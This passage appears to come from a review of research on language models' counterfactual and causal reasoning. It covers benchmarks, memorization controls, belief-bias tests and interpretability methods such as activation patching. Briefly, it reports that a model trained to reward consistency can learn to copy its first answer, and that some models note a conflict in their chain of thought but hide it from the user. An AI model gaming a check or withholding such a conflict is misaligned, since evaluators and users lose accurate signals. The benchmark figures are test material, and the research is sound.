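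Sometimes the evidence doesn't determine the hidden number. If this program returned only the remainder after division by 5, and returned 0 when x was 20, then r could be 5, 6, 7 or 8. With x = 1, the possible results would be 4, 0, 1 and 2. A model must list all four results for the answer to count as an exact match.

| Model | Simple conditions | Longer conditions | Three hidden numbers | While loops |
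|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.6 | 32.9 | 41.7 | 4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.6 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 46.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 69.1 | 77.9 | 47.9 | 63.1 |
| o4-mini | 76.2 | 90.2 | 42.3 | 74.4 |

The table gives the percentage of exact matches for models from 2024 and 2025. Vashishtha and colleagues report that accuracy dropped by 25–40% between the second-level and third-level versions for models such as o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Part of this drop comes from having to list every possible result, which the second-level version never requires. On the programs with simple conditions, o4-mini scored 91.1 when incomplete lists received partial credit and 76.2 when only complete lists counted.

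The written reasoning gives more direct evidence of trouble with abduction. Some models assumed a value for the hidden number when the problem looked complicated, and others got lost in unnecessary cases. Vashishtha and colleagues also class trying every possible value as a failure. That seems too harsh, because trying all seven values is a good way to find a number from 2 to 8.

They then trained small Qwen2.5 models on programs with simple conditions. Imitating the reasoning of a stronger model raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 13.9% to 59.0% on new programs of the same kind, but lowered its score on while loops from 3.3% to 2.1%. Reinforcement learning raised the two scores to 67.8% and 8.1%, and the improvement carried over to word problems with a hidden cost or quantity. Lu et al. also found that reinforcement learning did better on 790 simple CLadder counterfactuals,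 but models trained to answer directly did better on the paper's own harder counterfactuals. Training on questions with checkable answers can therefore teach some general skill at counterfactuals, though not a reliable one.

### Which step fails

A wrong final answer doesn't show where the calculation went wrong. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, tested four stages of the reasoning separately on 11 existing datasets, which included text, pictures, mathematics and code. They gave the model the correct results of all earlier stages, so a mistake at one stage could not cause mistakes at later ones.

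The running example is a student from a low-income family who had no tutoring, studied 5 hours a week and scored 78 on an exam. The question is what the student would have scored with tutoring.

1. Find the variables: tutoring, family income, study time and exam score.
2. Draw the causal graph, with arrows such as the one from tutoring to study time.
3. Identify the intervention, which is that the student gets tutoring.
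4. Compute the outcome. In the example, study time rises to 9 hours and the score to 85.

The models did well at identifying the intervention and at drawing the graph, where most scores were above 0.9 out of 1. They had more trouble finding the variables, especially the mediator, which is the intermediate step through which a cause has its effect (study time in the example). They also had trouble computing the outcome, even when given the correct graph. GPT-5's outcome scores ranged from 88.0 on a set of everyday what-if questions to 69.4 on a code-writing task. Llama 4 Scout, a smaller open model, scored 63.5 and 39.2 on the same two sets.

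The good results for graphs are less impressive than they seem, because every problem uses the same four roles and the arrows mostly follow from the roles. For example, once a model has identified study time as the mediator, the arrows from tutoring to study time and from study time to the score follow by definition.

The results for mediators may be too pessimistic. In one item, a runner collapses during a marathon and the expected mediator is dehydration. Yang and colleagues treat "overexertion" as a mistake caused by overthinking, but many readers would find it just as good an answer. The outcome scores are also hard to compare across datasets, because predicting what a program does and interpreting a picture require different skills.

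The errors in CounterBench are consistent with this weakness in the last stage. Chen and colleagues examined a sample of wrong answers under CausalCoT and found that in 86% of them the model had identified the causal relationships correctly but then drew the wrong inference. A mistake like the one about Plog could easily fall into this group, even though it began with an arrow that left out the word "not", because a model can have the right graph and still lack the rules it needs for the calculation.

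### Following a change through running software

Real software allows longer chains of consequences than most invented stories. *CTE-Bench* (Zhang, 2026) uses six small Python services, including a bank ledger, a shopping cart and a rate limiter, which restricts how many requests a user can make. In each of 255 scenarios, the model receives the code, a record of earlier calls and responses, and one change to the code or stored data. It then predicts the responses to 40 further calls, and a program checks the predictions by running the service.

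The change takes effect only after the recorded calls, so the model has to predict what happens next, not what would have happened if the code had always been different. The task still resembles Pearl's three steps, because the model must infer the stored state from the record, apply the change and calculate forward.

In one scenario, an edit makes the rate limiter reject requests of size 1. The eighth call has size 1, so it now fails. The ninth call still succeeds but returns a count of 3 instead of 4, because the eighth call no longer adds to the total. A model that looked only for calls of size 1 would miss this delayed effect. Since the edit alters just 6 of the 40 responses, a model that ignored it could get 34 right. Zhang's main score therefore covers only the responses that the edit alters.

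| Model | Correct earlier responses shown | Earlier responses withheld | Model's own predictions shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 61.7 | 29.0 | 33.2 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 61.2 | 24.6 | 27.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.4 | 25.1 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 54.3 | 23.2 | 24.8 |

The columns differ in how much information the model has about earlier calls in the set of 40. When the models had to rely on their own earlier predictions, their first mistake typically came at the second or third call. Only DeepSeek got all 40 responses right in any scenario, and it did so in 3 of the 255.

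Some of the mistakes look like premise drift. With correct earlier responses shown, 34.3% of DeepSeek's wrong predictions were exactly what the unchanged service would have returned. However, in matching scenarios where the edit had no effect on the responses, DeepSeek still got about a fifth wrong. A model that fell back on the old behaviour would have got those right.

Zhang turned reasoning off for Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen, or asked the provider to do so, which probably lowered their scores. In a probe of 24 scenarios with delayed effects, which Zhang describes as preliminary, DeepSeek V4-Flash rose from 20 to 29 correct answers out of 37 (54.1% to 78.4%) with reasoning on. A larger comparison on 233 scenarios gave a similar gain, from 62.3% to 81.1%.

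In both comparisons, the model saw the correct earlier responses. When Zhang withheld them, reasoning raised the score only from 24.6% to 34.5%. Reasoning therefore helped DeepSeek much more with the next response than with tracking the service over many calls. Working out how a decision would have played out over several years requires the second skill.

### Working out the rules from experiments

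The tests described so far mostly give the model the causal rules, but *ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) withholds them. The model receives tables of yes-or-no values from an invented system, including some from experiments that held certain variables fixed. It must write a formula for each variable that the others determine. A program then runs the formulas on the experiments in the prompt and on new ones.

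New experiments can reveal that a formula fit the tables only by luck. Suppose A and B have the same value in every table. The formulas "Y = A" and "Y = B" then fit equally well, but they predict different values of Y in an experiment that sets A to 1 and B to 0. Any formula that gives the correct values gets full credit, however the model writes it.

Batzoglou varied how much the prompt revealed about the same 100 systems. The table shows how often each model's formulas reproduced all the evidence in the prompt. Root variables are those that nothing else in the system affects.

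| Model | Causal order given | Causal order hidden | Order and root variables hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 62% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 28% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 11% | 4% |

Hiding the order did not lower GPT-5.4's score on this measure, but it sharply lowered the other two models' scores. On a larger set of 250 systems with hidden order, GPT-5.4 reproduced the evidence in 62.8% of cases, but it both reproduced the evidence and got every new experiment right in only 29.2%. Some of that gap was unavoidable, because limited evidence can fit several sets of formulas. When Batzoglou added experiments until no known alternative still fit, every answer that reproduced the evidence also got the new experiments right.

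The models did much better when given a working set of formulas. Batzoglou asked them to find a different set that also fitted the evidence, along with an experiment that would tell the two apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 95% of these tasks with hidden order, compared with 11% when it had to find the formulas itself. The two tasks differ, and a small edit to the given formulas was usually enough, but the gap suggests that finding the structure is much harder for these models than using it.

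None of the models could run code. A conventional search program reproduced the evidence for 90% of the 250 hidden-order systems, so a model that could write and run such a program might score far higher.

### Changing a premise and changing it back

All of these tests need an answer key, which ordinary questions don't have. *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check that works without an answer key, called double counterfactual consistency. The model answers a question, changes a premise and answers again, then reverses the change and answers a third time. The first and third answers should match.

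Suppose three boxes hold four pencils each. Asked for the total number of pencils, the model should answer 12. If the model changes the number of boxes to five, its answer should become 20, and if it then changes the number back to three, its answer should return to 12.

A model can pass this check and still be wrong. If it adds the numbers instead of multiplying them, it will answer 7, 9 and 7, which is consistent but wrong every time. A model that ignores the changed premise altogether (complete premise drift) will answer 12, 12 and 12, and can get a perfect score because the check doesn't use the middle answer.

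A model can also pass by repeating its first answer. In the usual version of the method, the model writes all three answers in one response, so it can still see the first when it writes the third. Lin and colleagues warn that a model rewarded for consistency during training can learn this shortcut. They recommend stopping the training early or, where the risk matters more, running the three steps separately.

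A failed check is ambiguous too. In the failures Lin and colleagues describe for Phi-4 and Qwen3 8B, the model did not correctly reverse its own change, so the third question no longer matched the first. That is a mistake in writing the question, which may have little to do with working out consequences.

The method was more useful for filtering answers. Lin and colleagues had several small open models try again until the first and third answers matched, which took about four attempts on average. This improved accuracy on school mathematics problems with an added condition, but on altered programming problems only the Llama models benefited.

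### What the questions supply

A formal causal question usually supplies most of the information that is hard to work out in a real one. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes CLadder and similar tests as measures of "execution accuracy", because the problem statement already contains the information needed for the inference. For example, a CLadder prompt lists the causes of a dark room. CoBe leaves the model to work out which variables affect which, and WhatIfBench doesn't even list the variables.

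The results above suggest that this difference matters. Models had trouble finding mediators in Yang and colleagues' study and formulas in ReplaySCM, and both tasks require them to supply some of the structure. A model could therefore do very well on questions like those in CounterBench and still answer questions about history or business poorly because it starts from the wrong causes.

Formal tests also tend to assume that every question has a definite answer. *CausalT5k* (2026) includes counterfactuals whose answer depends on facts that the question leaves open, and it accepts "conditional" as an answer as well as "valid" and "invalid". For example, a reader who doesn't know whether there was a backup gunman can't say for certain whether Kennedy would have lived. CLadder and CounterBench allow only yes or no, so they can't reward a model for recognizing that it doesn't have enough information,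 or penalize one for inventing the missing facts.

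## Controls for memorized wording and known facts

When Clarke and colleagues deleted the causal diagram from CLadder questions, five leading models answered almost as well as before, so they could reach the answer without it. A model can answer correctly without working out the consequences of a premise if it saw the same question in training, if the wording resembles other text with the same answer, or if it already knows the answer as a fact about the world. A memorization control changes a test to remove one of these kinds of help, but often leaves the others in place.

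### Matching the control to the help

Testing a model on new questions rules out the possibility that it has already seen them, which old public collections can't do. Yang, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, cite experiments in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorized all or much of the Tübingen collection of cause-effect pairs. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) introduced one remedy, CausalProbe-2024, whose questions come from news articles that appeared after the models' training data ended, according to Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*. But a model can still answer a new question with known facts. For example, it can explain why this year's drought raised food prices by repeating what people wrote about earlier droughts.

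Replacing or rewording the names in a question keeps a model from relying on familiar wording. Yang and colleagues mention a study in which accuracy fell when "pets" replaced "cats" in questions about what to feed the animal. They also warn that in multiple-choice tests a model can pick the option whose wording is most similar to the question's.

To stop a model from relying on known facts, researchers can give it a premise that contradicts them. This creates a knowledge conflict, a clash between the premise and something the model learned in training. A model that answers from memory will then be wrong.

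Yang and colleagues reviewed 39 datasets and tasks and concluded that models could answer "a significant proportion" of them by retrieving knowledge, though they did not count the individual questions. One of their examples is the question of what will happen if someone forgets an umbrella and it rains in the afternoon. Training text contains many stories about rain and umbrellas, so a model can repeat the usual ending. Yang and colleagues therefore want tests to use fictional or uninformative settings. They note that people also answer the umbrella question from memory but could answer a similar question about a fictional world.

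They also accept that causal reasoning requires everyday knowledge. This limits what a control should remove, because someone asked whether a glass would have broken on stone should use what they know about glass.

### Replacing names with placeholders

Yu and Zhou's method, Caliper, replaces meaningful words with symbols. "Smoking" becomes X1, "cancer" becomes X2, and the numbers and the rest of the sentence stay the same. They applied it to three benchmarks:

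- **CLadder**, with 500 everyday-language questions from each level of Pearl's ladder.
- **CRASS**, which has 274 counterfactual questions about everyday situations, each with four possible answers.
- **e-CARE**, a collection of over 21,000 causal questions that Du, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *e-CARE*, released with written explanations. The model reads about an event and picks the likelier of two causes or effects. Yu and Zhou used 1,000 of these questions.

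The table shows how many percentage points each model lost when placeholders replaced the names. The CLadder column covers only questions about interventions.

| Model | CLadder | CRASS | e-CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 6.2 | 22.6 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.8 | excluded | excluded |
| Mistral-7B | 7.2 | 34.0 | 11.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2 | 30.7 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.6 | 20.9 | 13.8 |
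| Llama-3.3-70B | 9.8 | 22.3 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5.2 | 33.6 | 19.6 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 6.8 | 27.0 | 12.5 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 5.8 | 22.3 | 16.3 |
| Hermes-3-405B | −0.8 | 33.2 | 18.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.2 | 32.1 | 16.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8.4 | 35.8 | 20.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.8 | 37.6 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3-Max | 5.0 | 22.8 | 18.4 |

Yu and Zhou excluded Qwen2.5-7B from two benchmarks because it gave the same answer to every question. Performance dropped in 39 of the 40 remaining combinations of model and benchmark. They conclude that the models show little evidence of causal reasoning once the familiar words are gone. Whether this conclusion follows depends on what the words contributed, which differs between the benchmarks.

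#### When the question states the numbers

A CLadder question gives all the probabilities needed to answer it, so a model that calculates should do as well with placeholders as with names. But the placeholders must leave the question intact, and in two of Yu and Zhou's three published examples they don't. In one, an alarm rings for 42% of people who don't drink coffee and 66% of people who do, and the question is whether drinking coffee makes the alarm more likely to ring. Caliper replaced "drinking" with X2 but left "drink" unchanged, so the altered question asks about "X2 coffee", which doesn't appear in the data. In the other, the data are about freckles, now called X3, but the printed question asks about X2, which stands for "treatment".

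Yu and Zhou acknowledge that some questions became slightly ungrammatical. They argue that this can't be the main cause of the lower scores, because the five smaller models lost 10.7 points on questions about the average effect of a treatment and none on first-level questions. However, those models scored only 51% on first-level questions with the original names, which is about chance, so their scores had little room to fall. The drop on counterfactual questions was also small (from 56.0% to 53.4%), perhaps for the same reason.

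The coffee example also fits poorly with the idea that models relied on known facts. Coffee doesn't set off alarms, yet Qwen2.5-14B correctly answered "yes" to the original question with almost complete confidence.

Other results support Yu and Zhou better. Accuracy fell by an average of 21.3 points in stories about vaccines and 12.1 in stories about smoking, topics on which the training text contains firm causal claims, but rose by 8.8 points in stories about water. On CLadder's intact questions with invented words, the smaller models did little better than chance. Familiar names therefore probably helped these models.

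The main test required an immediate answer with no written reasoning, so its results don't show that the models were unable to calculate. After five worked examples, Qwen2.5-14B got 72.2% of the renamed questions right, more than the 64.0% it scored on the original questions without examples. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, lost only 3.2 points on CLadder, though about a fifth of its outputs contained no usable answer.

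#### When the words are the evidence

CRASS and e-CARE leave most of the relevant facts unstated. Suppose a man drops a glass on a carpet, and the question is what would have happened if it had landed on stone. If placeholders replace the nouns, X1 drops an X2 on an X3, and the question is what would have happened if it had landed on an X4. Nobody can tell whether the X2 would break, because the only evidence was in the words "glass" and "stone". Even a model that reasoned perfectly would lose accuracy on such questions.

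Yu and Zhou do not address this objection directly. They replace only nouns and names in these two benchmarks, and they argue that the remaining verbs and connecting words preserve the relation between the premise and the options. Right answers became wrong more often when they replaced more nouns. In e-CARE, this happened 20.9% of the time with at most two replacements and 36.9% with eight or more. They take this as a sign that models depend on memorized wording, but we would also expect it if each replacement removed some of the evidence.

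The size of the drop is equally ambiguous. The nine larger models fell from 91.6% to 62.0% on CRASS, slightly more than the smaller models did. Larger models know more, so removing the words that cue that knowledge can lower their scores more.

Giving the renamed questions to people would show how much of the drop is unavoidable. Researchers could also add the missing facts, for example that an X2 breaks on an X4 but not on an X3. If a model still failed, that would be evidence against its reasoning. Some e-CARE questions would remain doubtful even then. In one that Yang and colleagues quote, a man analyzes the composition of some soil, and the two effects to choose from are "He discovered many different elements" and "He did it".

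### Same events, opposite answers

Another control makes familiar wording misleading. *CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) contains pairs of yes-or-no questions that mention the same three events but have opposite answers. In one pair, the answer to "Does an increase in umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon?" is no, because the monsoon causes both. The answer to "Does the monsoon cause an increase in umbrella sales and traffic jams?" is yes. The model trains on one question from each pair and is tested on the other, so it will be wrong if it gives the answer it learned for the most similar question.

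The form of the question doesn't reveal the answer either, because other pairs have the opposite answer. Typing practice increases typing speed during city budget week, but city budget week doesn't increase typing practice or speed.

Wang and colleagues trained one small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, in three ways and tested it on 1,000 questions for each causal structure.

| Training | Common cause | Chain | Common effect |
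|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Reasoning steps and answers | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
| Reasoning steps, gradually removed | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |

They attribute the low scores after answer-only training to the model relying on similar wording. But a model that relied entirely on similar wording would get nearly every question wrong. This one did about as well as before training, so the training seems to have taught it very little.

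The improvement with reasoning steps is hard to interpret because the steps reveal the causal structure. The model might be trained on text saying that umbrella sales do not cause traffic jams and that the monsoon explains the connection between them, then tested on whether the monsoon causes both. The model has to apply what it learned to a new question, which takes more than copying, but it doesn't have to work out the causal structure itself.

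Another experiment put irrelevant text before the reasoning steps. Accuracy fell by an average of 16.1 points for the model trained on full reasoning steps and 9.2 points for the one whose steps were gradually removed. Both models were therefore easy to distract, but this result doesn't show that either had been matching words.

CausalFlip also leaves known facts unchanged. A model that has learned what a monsoon does can answer both questions in the pair, so the test controls for wording but can't measure whether a model would accept a premise that contradicts what it has learned.

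### Premises that contradict known facts

Logic problems can test whether a conclusion follows from its premises, regardless of whether it is true. "All cats are dogs" implies "some cats are dogs", although both statements are false. People tend to judge such arguments by whether they believe the conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias.

Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on six datasets in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (first titled *If Pigs Could Fly*). One dataset was their own CounterLogic, which has 1,800 problems in nine logical forms. Half of CounterLogic's arguments are valid, and half have factually true conclusions. Across the six datasets, the models correctly accepted valid arguments 72% of the time when the conclusion agreed with known facts and 58% when it conflicted with them.

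The average combines datasets with very different gaps. The gap was 27 points on a set of syllogisms but only about 4 points on CounterLogic, where the 11 models averaged 75.6% and 71.3%. In the other four datasets, the models themselves labeled which conclusions were factually true. The true and false conclusions also belonged to different problems, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap in those datasets.

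Joishy and colleagues also replaced the words in the syllogisms with random strings, such as "nsjf" for "cat". Models did best when the content agreed with their knowledge, worse with random strings and worst when the content conflicted with their knowledge. The random strings show that known facts both help and hinder, which a comparison of only true and false content would not. They also avoid Caliper's problem, since a syllogism contains everything needed to judge its validity.

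Their remedy, Flag & Reason, is to ask the model first whether the conclusion is factually correct and then whether it follows from the premises. This halved the average gap, from 14 points to 7. On syllogisms with false conclusions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.1% to 99.8%, so it could already do the logic. But Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on syllogisms overall fell from 95.5% to 84.1%, and the remedy stopped working when the researchers put both questions in one prompt.

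#### Stories with unusual causes

Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, studied the same conflict in short stories. In one, a woman's stressful job leads to a lack of sleep, which makes her unusually cheerful, and her cheerfulness improves her thinking. The model is asked whether, in the story, the stressful job leads to increased happiness. A model wrote some of the stories around causal links from a public database, and the researchers assembled others from real sentences. The main results are for GPT-4o.

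| Stories | Direct answer | With chain of thought | From the extracted causal order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written, no conflict | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Model-written, conflict | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| Real sentences, no conflict | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Real sentences, conflict | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

Writing out its reasoning helped GPT-4o only a little. For the last column, GPT-4o listed the story's events in causal order, and the researchers read the answer off the list without asking it anything further. The high scores in that column show that GPT-4o had understood even the stories that conflicted with its knowledge. Its direct answers may have failed because it judged whether the link was plausible rather than whether the story contained it. In one conflicting story, the erosion of a stream bank led to higher prices, and a reader could easily think a question about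 that link was about the real world.

Event order had a similar effect. GPT-4o did worse when a story mentioned effects before causes, such as a charity fundraiser, then the wine tasting that made it possible, then the art exhibition that led to the tasting. Having the model list the events in causal order solved this problem too, but the benefit disappeared when the model received the story again along with its list. Changing the names would not remove this cue, because the story would still mention the events in the same order.

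#### Combining a false premise with stored knowledge

A what-if question usually requires a model to set one fact aside and keep using others. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) give an example in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*: if Paris were in Italy, which country would the Eiffel Tower be in? The model must set aside the fact that Paris is in France but remember that the tower is in Paris.

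They gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 (Thinking), a reasoning model, yes-or-no questions with four kinds of premise:

| Premise | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with known facts | Heavy rain causes flooding. Does it damage infrastructure? | 90–100% |
| Adds a new fact | Heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60–75% |
| Contradicts known facts | Heavy rain makes deserts expand. Does it help cacti grow? | Near 50% |
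| Irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does heavy rain cause flooding? | High; almost 100% for GPT-5 |

Further training on 160 examples raised GPT-4o's score to about 90% when the premise added a fact, but barely helped when the premise contradicted what the model had learned.

Yamin and colleagues conclude that models often ignore the premise and rely on stored facts instead, but the wording of the questions makes this uncertain. The researchers tell the model to assume that the first event causes the second, then ask whether one event "logically" causes another, and invite the model to extrapolate. In the cactus example, the intended answer is "yes", because deserts suit cacti. But heavy rain can also kill a cactus, and nothing in the prompt rules out that effect, so a careful reader might answer "no" without ignoring the premise. The researchers do not report how often people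 give the intended answers to these questions.

They also trained small networks from scratch on invented facts, which avoids this ambiguity. Networks trained on false premises after they had learned the facts soon began to repeat whatever the premise mentioned, and never learned to ignore irrelevant premises. When this training took place while the networks were learning the facts, accuracy approached 100% on every kind of premise. Networks of this type can therefore learn when to disregard a fact, but it may be difficult for them to learn this after they have learned the facts.

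### Newer models

Some newer models have almost no belief bias on syllogisms. The table shows results for seven of the 14 models in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025).

| Model | Logic agrees with belief | Logic conflicts with belief |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| GLM-4.6 | 99.4% | 97.5% |
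| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0% | 35.2% |

Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking is a reasoning model and still has a gap of 28 points, so training a model to reason at length is apparently not enough to close it. Size doesn't explain the pattern either, since GPT-OSS-20B is much smaller than Llama 3.3 70B.

Leading models in 2026 usually followed a statement that contradicted their knowledge, but some did so less often when the conflict built up over several messages. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 followed such statements 98.2% of the time when they appeared in a single message and 84.0% of the time in the longer exchanges. In those exchanges, the rate was 94.6% for the facts it was least sure of and 71.0% for those it was most sure of. Claude showed almost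 the same pattern, while Gemini stayed near 95% throughout. The single-message results make it less likely that ignoring the premises explains GPT-5's score of near 50% on the cactus questions.

A model should accept "Suppose Paris were in Italy" as a premise, but it should not believe an article that says Paris is in Italy. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (November 2026) examined which answer models choose when a text conflicts with what they know. GPT and Claude kept to their own knowledge most often, and GPT-5.4 pointed out the conflict most often. Gemini and two open models often noted a conflict in their chain of thought but did not mention it in their explanation to the user. A test that doesn't make clear whether a statement is a premise or a claim can therefore mark sensible skepticism as a failure of reasoning.

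### What a sound test needs

The 2026 SemEval competition on syllogisms controlled for belief by design. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes its 960 problems, which are balanced between valid and invalid arguments and between believable and unbelievable ones. Entrants lost points if believability influenced their answers:

Score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

The content effect measures how much known facts influence a model's answers, and a value of zero leaves the accuracy unchanged. A single score can't show whether a model was inaccurate or biased, so reporting accuracy and the content effect as well is useful.

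The same approach would work for counterfactuals if each question also had a version with invented words. Here is how it might look for the dropped glass:

| Rule in the prompt | What happened | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses break on stone but not on carpet | A glass fell on carpet and survived | Would it have broken on stone? | Yes |
| Daxes break on feps but not on wugs | A dax fell on a wug and survived | Would it have broken on a fep? | Yes |
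| Glasses break on carpet but not on stone | A glass fell on carpet and broke | Would it have broken on stone? | No |
| Daxes break on wugs but not on feps | A dax fell on a wug and broke | Would it have broken on a fep? | No |

The difference between the first two rows measures how much known facts help, and the difference between the last two measures how much they hinder. In each comparison, the logic and the correct answer stay the same. The invented words remove no evidence because the rule states everything the model needs. A program can make up new words for every test, so no model will have seen the questions.

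Some questions should include an irrelevant rule to catch a model that repeats whatever the premise mentions. The prompt should say that its rules replace the real ones, and a comprehension check should confirm that the model has understood this. Researchers should also test the model with and without written reasoning, and give a sample of the questions to people. The model has to score well above chance on the familiar version, because otherwise its score can't drop much on the counterfactual one.

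Researchers can't treat a question such as "What would have happened without smartphones?" this way, because a good answer draws on knowledge of the real world. They can still vary the premise, for example by asking what would have happened if smartphones had arrived ten years earlier, and check whether downstream events change accordingly while the rest of history stays the same.

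## What happens inside a model when a premise is changed

The tests described so far evaluate a model by its answers. Anyone with a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can also record what the network computes before it answers, change part of that computation, and see whether the answer changes. This method can distinguish between two processes that produce the same text. Because it requires the weights, almost all of this work uses open models, which are mostly smaller or older than the leading ones.

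### Attention heads and activation patching

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called the token's internal state. The states pass through a series of layers, and each layer adds an update to each state. GPT-2 small, for example, has 12 layers and uses 768 numbers per token. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's state into a score for every possible next token.

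Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another. Each head works in three steps:

1. It computes a list of numbers called a query for the current token, and two more lists, a key and a value, for that token and every earlier one.
2. It multiplies the query by each key to get a score, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If there were only two tokens, with scores of 4 and 1, their weights would be about 95% and 5%.
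3. It averages the values according to these weights and adds the result to the current token's state.

Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of a model into another to test whether that state changes the output. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) used it on short stories about two people who can't see each other's actions. In a simplified version, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The main model was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers.

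1. Run the model on this story. It answers "coffee".
2. Run it on a second story, in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, and Bob then fills the bottle with some other new drink. The model answers "tea". Save the internal state at the last token of the prompt after every layer.
3. Run the first story again, but after one chosen layer, replace the state at the last token with the saved one. Let the remaining layers compute as usual.
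4. Record the answer, and repeat for every other layer.

When the researchers replaced the state after layer 56 or later, the model answered "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories, because the copied state already contained the answer to the second story. When they replaced it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The copied state must have held something like "the drink mentioned first", which is tea in the second story and beer in the first. Between layers 52 and 56, the model used the drink's position in the story to retrieve the word.

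### Information that a network holds but does not use

A simpler method is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a fact from the model's internal states. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in those states, but the model may never use it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the large number of comparisons. The paper reports a similar result for BERT, an early language model, with its weights set at random. A probe could still tell positive from negative film reviews more accurately than guessing. The network had learned nothing about films, but random weights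 still give different words different internal states, and a probe can learn which words go with praise.

Other methods have the same problem. One popular tool breaks internal states down into features and uses a language model to describe each feature. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found that in many settings the scores for these descriptions were similar for trained and random networks.

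Patching is better evidence of use because it tests what happens when the state is changed, but it can mislead. If a network has two routes to an answer, blocking one may have no effect, as in the Kennedy example with a backup gunman. Patching can also activate a route that the network does not normally use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on randomized versions of the network and reporting how far the real network's result exceeds the randomized results. Twenty randomized versions are enough for a significance test at the usual 5% level.

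The "beer" result is hard to dismiss in this way. An untrained network could not answer the questions, and Prakash and colleagues had predicted a specific answer that neither unaltered run gives. They got the same result whether they copied the whole state or only a small part. However, they used only stories that the model had answered correctly, so the experiment explains only its correct answers.

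### A stated falsehood against a remembered fact

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, looked inside models when a prompt contradicted a remembered fact, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model could continue with the stated word, "Google", or the remembered one, "Apple". GPT-2 small scored the stated word higher on 96% of 10,000 such prompts.

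To find where this happened, the researchers converted the output of each part of the network into scores for the two words. Attention heads contributed more than the feed-forward blocks to the lead of the stated word, "Google", and most of the difference arose in the later layers. A few heads shifted the scores toward the remembered word, "Apple", mainly by lowering the score of "Google" rather than raising that of "Apple". When the researchers multiplied the attention from two of these heads to the stated word by five, GPT-2 produced the remembered word about half the time instead of 4%.

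Two groups at the University of Amsterdam repeated the work in 2025. Both confirmed that these heads affect the outcome in GPT-2 small and in Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They disagreed with the original study about what the heads do and how far the finding generalizes.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) extended the test to Llama 3.1 8B in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* and found much less specialization among the heads. Amplifying the two heads that most favored the remembered word raised that word's share only from 15% to 22%, and switching off the head that most favored the stated word had a similarly mild effect. The newer model may spread the work over more heads. The method could also be missing part of the process, because about half of each word's final score appeared in the last layer.

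In another version of the prompt, a question replaced the repeated sentence: "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. What company developed iPhone? Answer:". In others, a different word replaced "Redefine". The table shows how often GPT-2 small chose the remembered word, as a share of the cases where it gave one of the two words.

| Prompt | Unaltered model | Two heads amplified |
|---|---|---|
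| "Redefine", sentence repeated | 5.0% | 46.1% |
| "Validate", sentence repeated | 6.3% | 50.2% |
| "Fact Check", sentence repeated | 3.4% | 32.1% |
| "Review", sentence repeated | 1.9% | 30.8% |
| "Redefine", then a question | 49.8% | 94.0% |

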